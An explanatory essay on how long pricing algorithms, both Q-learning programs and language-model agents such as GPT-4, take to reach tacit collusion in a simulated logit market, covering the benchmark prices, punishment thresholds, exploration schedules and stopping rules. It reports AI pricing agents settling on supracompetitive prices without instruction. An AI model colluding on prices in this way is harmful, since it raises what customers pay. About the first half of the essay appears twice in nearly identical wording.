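# How long pricing agents take to reach tacit collusion, and whether short tests miss it

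## What is tacit collusion, and how is it measured in a simulated market?

Tacit collusion occurs when competing sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so or communicating. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to punish a price cut. Economists long thought human managers rarely achieve this, so competition authorities have been fairly relaxed about it. Interest in the subject revived when firms began to let software that learns from its own results set prices.

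In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They had two simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other in a simulated market, with no instruction to cooperate and no way to exchange messages. The programs ended up charging well above the competitive price, but took hundreds of thousands of rounds to do so. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into the same simulated market and found high prices within runs of 300 rounds.

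To compare those two numbers, we need to know what each group measured. Both experiments run in periods. In each period, every seller sets a price, customers buy, and each seller sees the prices and its own profit. A session runs from the first period until the experimenter stops it.

### The shared market and its two benchmark prices

When two sellers offer similar but not identical products, a seller that raises its price earns more on each unit but loses some customers, either to its rival or because they decide to buy nothing. The most profitable price balances these two effects and depends on what the rival charges. At the competitive price, which game theorists call the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone. This price is usually above cost because the products differ, so some customers will stay with a slightly more expensive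 seller. The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of both products would choose. It is higher because the owner still earns money from customers who switch from one product to the other.

Calvano and colleagues used a standard demand formula called logit, and Fish and colleagues copied their numbers. Seller 1's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1 ], with μ = 1/4.

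The 2 is the quality of each product. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing, whose quality is 0. μ sets how different the products seem to customers. The smaller it is, the more easily a price difference moves customers. The total number of customers is set to one, so q is a share of all potential buyers. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and profit is (p − 1) × q.

With this formula, a small price rise by one seller loses it customers at the rate q(1 − q)/μ. Setting the gain on remaining customers equal to the loss gives the competitive condition

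p − 1 = μ / (1 − q).

A single owner of both products loses customers only to the outside option, so the condition becomes p − 1 = μ / (1 − 2q). Neither equation has a simple closed-form solution, but trial and error on a calculator gives a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. The competitive price can be checked by hand. Each seller serves 0.471 of the customers at that price, and 0.25/(1 − 0.471) is 0.473, which is the margin over cost.

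The third number is what a seller could earn by cheating. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and seller 1 considers cutting its price for one period. If its rival stays at 1.925, seller 1's best price is 1.662.

| Situation | Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Sales of seller 1 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
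| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.622 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

High prices raise each seller's profit by about half, from 0.223 to 0.337. But if only one seller cuts its price, it earns 0.412, and the other earns less than under open competition. In a market that lasted one period, both sellers would cut their prices to 1.473.

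### Why a seller might not undercut

Repetition changes a seller's incentives, because its rival can respond in the next period. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the simplest strategy that responds to past prices. A seller charges the high price until anyone prices below it, and the competitive price from then on.

Whether this threat works depends on how much a seller cares about the future. Economists express that with the discount factor δ, the weight a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. A seller with δ = 0 looks only at today; one with δ = 0.95 counts a unit of profit next period as 0.95 now, the period after as 0.95², and so on. Staying at the monopoly price is worth 0.3375 every period, or 0.3375/(1 − δ) in total. Undercutting is worth 0.4117 once and then 0.2229 in every later period,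 or 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39.

The numerator is the one-time gain in profit from cheating. The denominator is the difference in profit between a period of cheating and a period of punishment. Calvano and colleagues also put the threshold for this permanent punishment at about 40 percent.

The learning programs run at δ = 0.95, far above the minimum needed to deter a price cut. At that value, a firm that cuts its price gains 0.074 once but loses 0.115 in each later period, a total loss of about 2.2 when discounted to the present. Even one period at the competitive price, followed by a return to 1.925, would deter the cut, because the discounted loss of 0.95 × 0.115 = 0.109 exceeds the gain of 0.074. In theory, then, a punishment can deter price cuts without being harsh or long.

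The threshold of 0.39 also applies only to the full monopoly price. If both sellers charge 1.70, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, undercutting raises a seller's profit by at most 0.017, and the same calculation gives a threshold near 0.17. Less patient sellers can therefore sustain smaller price increases. This fits the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, in which the programs' extra profit shrank smoothly as δ was lowered. The decline began while δ was still well above 0.4, and the extra profit was small at 0.35.

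The theory shows only that high prices *can* hold once both sellers expect punishment. It doesn't explain how two sellers who cannot talk would come to expect it, or which of the many sustainable prices they would settle on. Charging 1.473 forever is also an equilibrium. The sellers have to learn both the expectation and the price, which takes time.

### The profit gain

Since studies use different numbers of sellers and different demand settings, researchers need a common scale for how high prices have gone. Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain,

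Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A Δ of 0 means competitive profits and a Δ of 1 means monopoly profits. If both sellers charge 1.70, each earns 0.304, and Δ = (0.304 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223) ≈ 0.71. Half of the price increase from the competitive to the monopoly level brings in 71 percent of the extra profit, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. In their main experiment, Δ averaged 0.85 across 1,000 sessions. Two sellers charging the same price would reach that figure at roughly 1.77, noticeably below the monopoly price.

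Profits fall again when both sellers price above the monopoly level, so two sellers at about 2.14 also have a Δ of 0.71, although their customers pay far more. Fish and colleagues saw some language models settle above the monopoly price, and plotted prices alongside profits. Small values of Δ mean little in the original experiment, because the programs choose among 15 fixed prices that don't include the exact competitive price, 1.473. If the nearest available price is above that, sellers who compete as hard as the grid allows can show a Δ of up to about 0.12. Δ also depends on which periods are averaged. Calvano and colleagues measure it after the programs' behaviour has stopped changing, while Fish and colleagues average over the last 50 of their 300 periods.

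### High prices and collusion

Δ measures how high profits are but not why they are high, and economists disagree about how much the reason should matter in deciding whether to call the outcome collusion.

Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. These strategies produce high prices, but high prices can also have other causes. He gives the example of firms that lobby the government for a price floor and so charge more than competition would allow, without any firm rewarding or punishing another. Software can also produce high prices by accident. Calvano and colleagues mention pricing systems that leave out competitors when estimating demand, and therefore underestimate how sensitive customers are to price and charge too much.

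In 2008, the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak simulated a market in which learning programs chose how much to produce. The programs held back output, which raises prices, and Waltman and Kaymak described this as collusion. But they also tested programs with no memory, which cannot punish a rival, and programs that counted only the current period's profit, which punishment cannot deter. Those programs held back even more. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the programs failed to learn the best strategy, and I see no other explanation for why removing the threat of punishment would raise prices.

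## What is tacit collusion, and how is it measured in a simulated market?

In tacit collusion, competing sellers keep prices above the competitive level without making an agreement or talking to each other. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to punish a cut. Economists long thought this was very hard for human managers to achieve, which is partly why competition policy has been fairly lenient about it. Interest in the subject revived when firms began to delegate pricing to software that learns from its own results.

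Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other in a simulated market, with no instruction to cooperate and no way to exchange messages. The programs ended up charging well above the competitive price, but their behaviour took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the same simulated market and found high prices within runs of 300 rounds.

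To compare those two numbers, we need to know what each group measured. Both experiments run in periods. In each period, every seller sets a price, customers buy, and each seller sees all the prices and its own profit. A session is one complete run, from the first period until the experimenter stops it.

### The shared market and its two benchmark prices

When two sellers offer similar but not identical products, a seller that raises its price earns more on each unit but loses some customers, either to its rival or because they decide to buy nothing. For each price the rival might set, one price earns the seller the most profit. At the competitive price, both sellers are charging their best price given the other's, so neither gains by changing its price alone. (Game theorists call this the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.) The competitive price can be above cost because the products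 differ and some customers will stay with a slightly more expensive seller. The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of both products would choose. It is higher because the owner still makes a sale when a customer switches from one of its products to the other.

Calvano and colleagues used a standard demand formula called logit, and Fish and colleagues copied their settings. Seller 1's sales are

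q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1 ], with μ = 1/4.

The 2 is the quality of each product. The lone 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing, which has a quality of 0. The parameter μ measures how different the products seem to customers. When μ is smaller, customers switch more readily in response to a price difference. The number of potential customers is set to 1, so q is the share who buy the product. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so profit is (p − 1) × q.

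With this formula, a small price rise by one seller loses it customers at the rate q(1 − q)/μ. Setting the gain on the remaining customers equal to the loss gives the competitive condition

p − 1 = μ / (1 − q).

When a single owner raises both prices together, it loses customers only to the outside option, and the condition becomes p − 1 = μ / (1 − 2q). Solving both equations by trial and error on a calculator gives a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. At the competitive price, each seller serves 0.471 of the customers, and 0.25/(1 − 0.471) is 0.473, which matches the margin over cost.

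The third number is the profit a seller could earn by cheating. If both sellers charge 1.925 and seller 1 alone cuts its price for one period, its most profitable price is 1.662.

| Situation | Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Sales of seller 1 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
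| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.622 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

When both sellers keep prices high, each earns a profit of 0.337, about half more than the 0.223 it earns under competition. But if only one cuts its price, that seller earns 0.412 and the other earns less than it would under competition. In a market that lasted one period, each seller would have reason to cut from any common price above 1.473.

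### Why a seller might not undercut

Repetition changes a seller's incentives, because the rival can respond next period. Harrington (2019) gives a simple strategy for doing this in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. A seller charges the high price until any seller prices below it, and charges the competitive price from then on.

Whether this threat works depends on how much a seller cares about the future. Economists express that with the discount factor δ, the weight a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. A seller with δ = 0 looks only at today; one with δ = 0.95 counts a unit of profit next period as 0.95 now, the period after as 0.95², and so on. Staying at the monopoly price is worth 0.3375 every period, or 0.3375/(1 − δ) in total. Undercutting is worth 0.4117 once and then 0.2229 in every later period, or 0.4117 + δ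 × 0.2229/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39.

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference in profit between a period of cheating and a period of punishment. Calvano and colleagues also put the threshold for this permanent punishment at about 40 percent.

Their learning programs run at δ = 0.95, far above this threshold. At that value, cutting the price gains 0.074 but loses 0.115 in each later period, and those losses have a total present value of about 2.2. The punishment need not be permanent to deter the cut. A single period at the competitive price, followed by a return to 1.925, would be enough, because the discounted loss of 0.95 × 0.115 = 0.109 still exceeds the gain of 0.074.

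The threshold of 0.39 also applies only to the full monopoly price. If both sellers charge 1.70, about halfway between the benchmarks, the best undercut gains just 0.017, and the threshold falls to about 0.17. In theory, then, less patient sellers can sustain smaller price increases. At δ = 0.35 they could still sustain a common price of 1.85, which earns nearly all of the monopoly profit. But the programs of Calvano and colleagues captured only 16 percent of the extra profit available at δ = 0.35, compared with more than 80 percent at 0.95.

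The theory gives the prices that can hold once both sellers expect punishment. It doesn't explain how two sellers who cannot talk would come to expect it, or which of the many sustainable prices they would settle on. Charging 1.473 forever is also an equilibrium. The sellers have to learn both the expectation and the price, which takes time.

### The profit gain

Since studies vary the number of sellers and the demand settings, researchers need a common scale for how far a market has moved from competition. Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain,

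Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A Δ of 0 means competitive profits and a Δ of 1 means monopoly profits. If both sellers charge 1.70, each earns 0.304, and Δ = (0.304 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223) ≈ 0.71. Half of the price increase from the competitive to the monopoly level brings in 71 percent of the extra profit, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. Their headline result is an average Δ of 0.85 across the 1,000 sessions of their main experiment. Because of this flatness, two sellers charging the same price would reach that figure at roughly 1.77, noticeably short of the monopoly price.

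Δ falls when both sellers price above the monopoly level, because their profits fall, so two sellers at about 2.14 also score 0.71, although their customers pay far more. Some of the language models that Fish and colleagues tested did settle above the monopoly price. Small values of Δ mean little in the original experiment, because the programs choose among 15 fixed prices that don't include the exact competitive price of 1.473. Sellers who compete as hard as the grid allows can show a Δ of about 0.12 if they end up on the next available price above it. Δ also depends on which periods are averaged. Calvano and colleagues measure it after the programs' behaviour has stopped changing, while Fish and colleagues report average prices and profits over the last 50 of their 300 periods.

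### High prices and collusion

Δ measures how high profits are but not why they are high, and researchers disagree about how much the reason should matter in deciding whether to call the outcome collusion.

Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a high price and punish it for departing. These strategies produce high prices, but high prices can also have other causes. His example is a firm that lobbies the government for a price floor, which raises prices above the competitive level without any firm rewarding or punishing another. Software can also set high prices by accident. Calvano and colleagues mention pricing systems that leave out competitors when they estimate demand. Such a system underestimates how sensitive customers are to its price, so it may charge too much.

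In a 2008 simulation by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, learning programs chose how much to produce. The programs held back output, which raises prices, and Waltman and Kaymak described this as collusion. But they also tested programs with no memory, which could not punish a rival's earlier choices, and programs that counted only current profit, which future punishment could not deter. Those programs held back even more. If the threat of punishment had been keeping prices up, removing it should have lowered them. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the programs had failed to learn their best strategy.

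Harrington also uses a looser definition, in a 2024 preprint with Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Janusz Meylahn. They think it is premature to define algorithmic collusion precisely, so for now they apply the term whenever learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes (above the competitive level) that no human designed them to produce. Fish and colleagues explicitly adopt this definition. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) similarly applies the term to learning algorithms whose prices exceed the one-round equilibrium.

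A supracompetitive price is any price above 1.473 in this market, whatever its cause. Tacit collusion, in Harrington's sense, is the narrower case where fear of punishment keeps the price up and nobody has communicated. Seeming collusion is a high price that results from incomplete or faulty learning. Customers pay the same in either case while it lasts, but seeming collusion may end sooner because a seller could earn more by cutting its price. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop software that makes mistakes this large, and they see little reason for antitrust authorities to worry about seeming collusion.

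The time to reach collusion also depends on the definition. Under the loose definition, collusion is reached when prices have risen. Under Harrington's, it is reached when each program has learned to respond to a price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. An observer can confirm this only by examining the strategies, for instance by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching how the other responds.

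Neither definition matches the legal one. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act applies only if firms *agreed* to limit competition, and courts have nearly always wanted evidence of communication. Harrington concludes that collusion between autonomous programs is currently lawful and proposes ways to make it unlawful. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) reports no consensus on whether existing law covers it. *Artificial Collusion*, a study of Q-learning programs in the journal Management Science, concludes that competition agencies have no reason yet to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or write collusive intent into the code.

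### Two kinds of pricing agent

The programs in the older experiments use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each possible action in each situation and updates one entry per period. In the baseline of Calvano and colleagues, a situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so 15 possible prices give 225 situations and 3,375 entries. The program has no model of demand or of a rival, and it treats last period's prices only as numbers associated with good or bad results. It begins by choosing prices at random (exploration) and only gradually shifts towards the price with the highest value in its table. Any strategy it ends up with, including a punishment, comes from these trials. With moderate settings, learning took 850,000 periods on average.

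Fish and colleagues use a general-purpose language model, GPT-4 in the main experiment, as the pricing agent and give it a new written prompt in every period. The prompt contains an instruction to maximise the user's long-run profit, the cost per unit, both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods, the agent's own sales and profits, and the notes the model wrote to itself the period before. The model explains its reasoning, updates its notes and sets a price. The prompt does not include the demand formula, mention that the competitor is also a machine, or suggest retaliation. The agent has no table to fill, and whatever it knows about price wars and rivals comes from its training text, which is presumably why 300 periods can be enough for it to behave in a recognisable way. The prompt also gives no fixed δ, so the threshold of 0.39 applies to this agent only loosely. Fish and colleagues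 report similar results with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

Suppose a test stops both the Q-learning programs and the language models after 300 periods. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, a Q-learning program at that point still picks its price at random more than 99 percent of the time. The 15 prices on its grid average 1.70, so the record would show supracompetitive prices and a sizable profit gain even though the two programs had learned almost nothing. It would include none of the punishments that appear much later. The language models' record would show prices chosen for a reason, but not whether those prices would last another 3,000 periods.

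Harrington opens his article with a hypothetical bookseller whose manager installs a learning program and plans to watch it for a few months before deciding whether to keep it. Profits dip slightly at first, and prices start to climb only later, after a rival's program has also had time to adapt. A manager or regulator who ended the trial after the first few weeks would have seen the dip in profits but not the rise in prices.

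## Why do Q-learning agents need so many periods?

Calvano and colleagues deliberately chose programs that learn slowly. They wanted to see what the programs would eventually learn, and a session of hundreds of thousands of periods takes a computer only a few seconds. Learning takes that long because each program has a large table to fill and corrects one entry per period, each correction has to be small, and a program can't learn that price cuts bring punishment while its rival is still picking prices at random. Because of this last obstacle, the length of a session depends heavily on how quickly random pricing fades, which the experimenter sets in advance.

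### The baseline experiment

Two identical programs compete in the logit market from the previous section, choosing among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The learning rate α determines how far one new observation moves an entry in the table, and β determines how quickly exploration declines.

Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values each of α and β, with α between 0.025 and 0.25 and β up to 2 × 10⁻⁵. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of the 10,000 combinations, ending a session once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent for every combination, so the high prices don't depend on a particular choice of settings. The gain was largest when α and β were both low, but lowering either too far reduced it.

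The duration varied much more than the profit gain. Sessions took about 400,000 periods at the largest β and several million at the smallest. The average of 850,000 periods is for the midpoint of the grid, α = 0.125 and β = 10⁻⁵. Sessions took more than 1.5 million periods at the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶.

Even after all that time, the programs' pricing patterns differed between sessions. In the closely studied setting, both sellers charged the same constant price in 28 percent of sessions. In another 37 percent, each seller charged a constant price but the two prices differed, and in the rest the prices cycled. In about half of the sessions, each program had found a best reply to the other's final strategy, and the average loss from not finding one was only 0.2 percent.

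### One update, step by step

Each row of the program's table is a situation, and each column is a price that it could charge now. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in situation s and then choosing the best prices afterwards. At the end of each period, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ profit + δ × highest Q in the next row ]

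The part in square brackets is a fresh estimate, equal to the profit the program has just earned plus the discounted value of the situation it has moved into. The new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and this estimate.

Suppose that, early in a session with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, both sellers charged 1.78 last period and happen to charge it again this period.

1. The program looks up the old entry. Calvano and colleagues fill the table at the start with the value of charging each price forever against a rival that prices at random. At 1.78 this earns 0.2796 per period on average, and 0.2796/(1 − 0.95) = 5.592.
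2. It observes its profit, which is 0.322 when both sellers charge 1.78.
3. It finds the highest entry in the next row. The next situation is again "both charged 1.78", and the highest starting value there is 6.278, in the column for a price of 1.58.
4. It forms the fresh estimate, 0.322 + 0.95 × 6.278 = 6.286.
5. It mixes the two: 0.85 × 5.592 + 0.15 × 6.286 = 5.696.

The other 3,374 entries do not change. The profit contributed only 0.15 × 0.322 = 0.048 to the new entry, less than 1 percent of it. Most of the fresh estimate comes from other entries in the table, which are still guesses.

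The entry for 1.58 is still well above the entry for 1.78, at 6.278 against 5.696. So the next time both sellers have just charged 1.78, the program will cut its price to 1.58 unless it explores. If the rival charged 1.78 every time the program tried 1.78 in this row, and nothing else in the row changed, the entry for 1.78 would need about 28 such updates to overtake the one for 1.58.

### A large table and small steps

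After 300 periods, a program has corrected at most 300 of its 3,375 entries. If both sellers price entirely at random, the program needs roughly 29,000 periods to correct every entry at least once.

Each update removes only a small part of an entry's starting value. At α = 0.25, the highest learning rate on the grid, an update keeps 75 percent of the old entry, so the starting value still has a weight of about 32 percent (0.75⁴) after four updates. At α = 0.15, its weight is 52 percent after four updates and 4 percent after twenty. Calvano and colleagues consider an average of four visits per entry through random exploration barely enough for decent learning.

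A larger α would erase the starting value sooner, but it would also make the entries fluctuate more. Against a rival that prices at random, charging 1.58 this period is worth only 0.034 more than charging 1.78, while the profit from charging 1.78 ranges from 0.14 to 0.42, depending on the rival's price. At α = 0.25, a single lucky draw can raise the entry for 1.78 by 0.034, which is enough to wipe out the true difference. At α = 0.025, the same draw raises it by 0.003. The program has to average over many draws to identify the better price, and a high α gives earlier draws too little weight.

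These two obstacles explain only a small part of the delay. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that visiting each of the 3,375 entries twenty times would take 67,500 periods if both sellers always priced at random. The sessions at the midpoint of the grid lasted more than twelve times as long.

### How fast exploration fades

In period t, a program explores with probability

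ε = e^(−βt)

and otherwise charges the price with the highest entry in the current row. Exploring means picking any of the 15 prices with equal probability. At first ε is almost 1, and it never quite reaches 0. A program makes about 1/β random picks over an endless session, or 250,000 at β = 4 × 10⁻⁶.

Calvano and colleagues use the midpoint setting to explain why learning takes so long. They write that at β = 10⁻⁵ a program still has a 14 percent chance of choosing at random after 100,000 periods, but their formula gives e⁻¹, or 37 percent. The 14 percent may be the chance that both programs choose at random in the same period, which is 0.37 × 0.37. The higher figure strengthens their argument that the rival's behaviour is still too erratic for learning to settle, since at least one of the two programs is choosing at random in 60 percent of periods.

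The share of random picks falls below 1 percent when t reaches 4.6/β, because e^(−4.6) is about 0.01.

| β | Random picks fall below 1 percent after | Chance visits per entry | Average length of a session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 230,000 periods | 4.3 | about 400,000 periods |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 periods | 8.6 | 850,000 periods |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,150,000 periods | 21.5 | more than 1.5 million periods |

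Calvano and colleagues found that the programs settle only when exploration has nearly ended. An experimenter who sets the exploration decay rate β to 4 × 10⁻⁶ therefore commits the session to more than a million periods from the start.

The reason for choosing a small β appears in the third column, which gives the expected number of times that random picks alone bring a program to a particular entry. This takes three random picks: both sellers must have picked the right prices last period, and the program must pick the right price now. With n sellers, m prices and a memory of k periods, the expected number of chance visits is

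ν = (m − 1)ⁿ / ( m^(kn+n+1) × [1 − e^(−β(n+1))] ).

With two sellers, 15 prices, one period of memory and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, random exploration alone visits an entry in the Q-table 196/(759,375 × 0.000012), or about 21.5, times on average. The program visits some entries many more times when it chooses the price that looks best, but it can't rely on those visits to learn about situations that rarely come up.

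Because a chance visit takes three random picks, such visits become rare long before exploration does. At β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, nine-tenths of them happen in the first 192,000 periods, when each seller is pricing at random at least 46 percent of the time. The program therefore explores most of its table while its rival is behaving very differently from how it will later.

### Why a random rival can't teach punishment

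A seller that picks its prices at random charges the same average price whether or not its rival has just undercut it. A price cut therefore does not reduce the rival's expected profits in later periods, so the rival's best price is the one that earns the most in the current period. On this grid, that price is 1.58 in every situation. According to Frick, this is why programs cannot learn to collude while they are exploring. They first have to price deliberately often enough for one seller's choice to affect the other's next price.

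A program forms its early estimates against a rival that explores more than it will later. As the rival explores less, the program has to revise those estimates, while the rival revises its own. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes this as a moving target problem. A Q-learning program alone in a stable environment is certain to find the best policy if it visits every entry infinitely often, gradually stops exploring and adjusts its learning rate suitably. There is no general guarantee for two programs that learn from each other, so Calvano and colleagues had to run their programs and check whether they had settled.

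*Artificial Collusion* proves that, for any discount factor δ below 1, the only equilibrium is a competitive one whenever the exploration rate ε is close enough to 1. It also calculates thresholds for a smaller version of the market, in which each seller can charge only the competitive or the monopoly price. At δ = 0.95, punishing a price cut forever is an equilibrium strategy only when ε is below 0.515. A more forgiving strategy, which restores cooperation after an accidental price cut, requires ε below 0.292. A seller using it charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise.

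With β = 10⁻⁴, a faster decay than any on the original grid, ε reaches these two thresholds at periods 6,633 and 12,308. In 1,000 simulated sessions, almost no pairs of programs used the forgiving strategy before period 12,308, but 41 percent converged to it afterwards, mostly by period 40,000. Only 2.4 percent converged to permanent punishment, under which a single random price cut starts a lasting price war.

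These thresholds apply only to the two-price market. With 15 prices the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits, so nobody can check them all for equilibria. If the 0.292 threshold also held with 15 prices, the forgiving strategy would become an equilibrium only after about 308,000 periods for programs with β = 4 × 10⁻⁶.

Reaching the threshold makes collusion possible, but the programs still have to arrive at it by chance. At that stage most of them prefer the low price in every situation, so they charge the high price together only if both explore and both pick it. The chance of this is ε²/4, about 2 percent at period 12,308 and less than 0.01 percent at period 40,000. Doing so once is usually not enough, because a program's estimate for the high price has to overtake its estimate for the low one. This also has to happen in both programs at about the same time. If it happens in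 only one, that program charges the high price while the other undercuts it, and its estimate for the high price falls again.

The programs can therefore learn to collude only after they have become predictable enough and before their random picks become too rare. About 53 percent of the two-price sessions ended with a pair of strategies that was not an equilibrium.

### What a shorter schedule costs

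In the two-price market, raising β shortened the time agents took to reach the forgiving strategy, but it also reduced the share of sessions that ended in either of the two punishment strategies.

| β | Forgiving strategy becomes an equilibrium at period | Sessions ending in a punishment strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,230,860 | 55 percent |
| 10⁻⁴ | 12,309 | 46 percent |
| 10⁻³ | 1,231 | 16 percent |
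| 10⁻² | 123 | 1 percent |

Starting ε at 0.292 removes the initial wait, but convergence was still slow. About 36 percent of sessions reached the forgiving strategy, compared with 41 percent under the normal schedule.

Calvano and colleagues also tried Boltzmann exploration, in which a program picks prices with higher entries more often instead of giving all 15 the same chance. Their appendix reports one setting in which the programs settled in fewer than 400,000 periods, about a quarter of the usual time, with almost the same profit gain. But the programs learned less about how to defend high prices. Both had found best replies in only 9 percent of sessions, compared with about half under ordinary exploration, and a price cut was profitable in more than 15 percent.

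Random picks aren't necessary either. In another variation, Calvano and colleagues set every starting entry to 10, more than the 6.75 a seller would get from sharing the monopoly profit forever. When a program first tries a price, it earns less than the entry predicted, so the entry falls and the program moves on to a price it hasn't tried yet. Without any random picks, the profit gain reached 98 percent.

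The size of the table also affects how long exploration has to last. The table grows to 50,625 entries with three sellers, and to 759,375 with either four sellers or two sellers with a memory of two periods. When Calvano and colleagues added a third seller and left β at 4 × 10⁻⁶, the expected number of chance visits per entry fell from about 21 to 1, and the profit gain fell from 85 to 64 percent. Lowering β to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ and α to 0.05 raised the profit gain to 75 percent. At that β, random picks take about 19 million periods to fall below 1 percent. More realistic markets also enlarge the table. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) keeps the same one-entry update and formula for ε, but adds the current state of demand to each situation.

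At the other extreme, programs with no memory have a Q-table with a single row of 15 entries. With β raised to 10⁻⁴ and α to 0.25, Calvano and colleagues report that these programs converged in 5,000 periods, so the test of stability must have been shorter than the 100,000 unchanged periods required in the main experiment. Their profit gain was under 20 percent, not far above the 12 percent that the price grid alone can produce.

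## How do stopping rules and run length shape the result?

Q-learning programs keep updating their tables for as long as the simulation runs, so the experimenter has to decide when their behaviour has settled and which periods to measure.

### What the stopping rule checks

Calvano and colleagues end a session once neither program has changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row. With 225 situations and two programs, 450 preferred prices must all stay unchanged for that long. A session that never meets this condition ends after one billion periods, but nearly all of theirs met it.

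The rule depends only on which entry in each row of the table is highest, so the values can keep drifting as long as that entry stays highest. A program also updates only the entry it has just used, so a preferred price can pass the test simply because the situation hardly ever comes up. This is common late in a session. With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶ and a session of 1.5 million periods, each program makes only about 300 random picks during the last 100,000 periods, and its table has 3,375 entries.

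A session ends once preferred prices have gone 100,000 periods without changing. At β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the last change came, on average, after more than 1.4 million periods, when fewer than one pick in 250 was random. The online appendix of Calvano and colleagues maps session length for every combination of α and β, with contour lines at 0.5, 1 and 2 million periods, and they attribute the differences in length to the amount of exploration. At the slowest schedule on the grid, where β is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, random picks would take 23 million periods to fall below 1 percent by their formula.

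So the rule identifies when strategies have stopped changing under a given exploration schedule, but not whether they are any good.

### Equilibria and price cycles

Prices can keep changing after the programs' strategies are fixed. Each program's next price depends only on the pair of prices from the previous period, and there are 225 such pairs. Once the strategies are fixed and the programs stop exploring, the market must return to an earlier pair within 225 periods, and from then on it repeats the same sequence. Prices are constant if that sequence is one pair long and cycle otherwise.

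This is how the 1,000 sessions at α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶ ended:

| Final pattern | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Both programs play a best reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same constant price | 27.7 percent | 0.866 | 68.6 percent |
| Two different constant prices | 36.6 percent | 0.855 | 66.1 percent |
| Cycle of two periods | 23.8 percent | 0.846 | 29.4 percent |
| Cycle of three or more periods | 11.9 percent | 0.793 | 2.5 percent |

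Calvano and colleagues suggest that the two-period cycles may occur because the programs are alternating around a price that isn't on the grid. They think the longer cycles may reflect how hard it is to coordinate by trial and error. Part of the drop in best replies is mechanical, because a program in a two-period cycle has to play a best reply in two situations instead of one. At other settings of α and β, the share of sessions with constant prices ranged from roughly 30 percent to nearly 100 percent.

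Even in the longest cycles, programs gave up only 0.4 percent of their discounted profit on average by failing to find a best reply. That figure covers only the situations that keep recurring. Across all 225 situations the average loss was 1.8 percent, and the programs almost never learned best replies everywhere. Any punishment for a price cut happens in situations that don't normally arise, so the programs have learned how to punish price cuts less thoroughly than they have learned their everyday prices.

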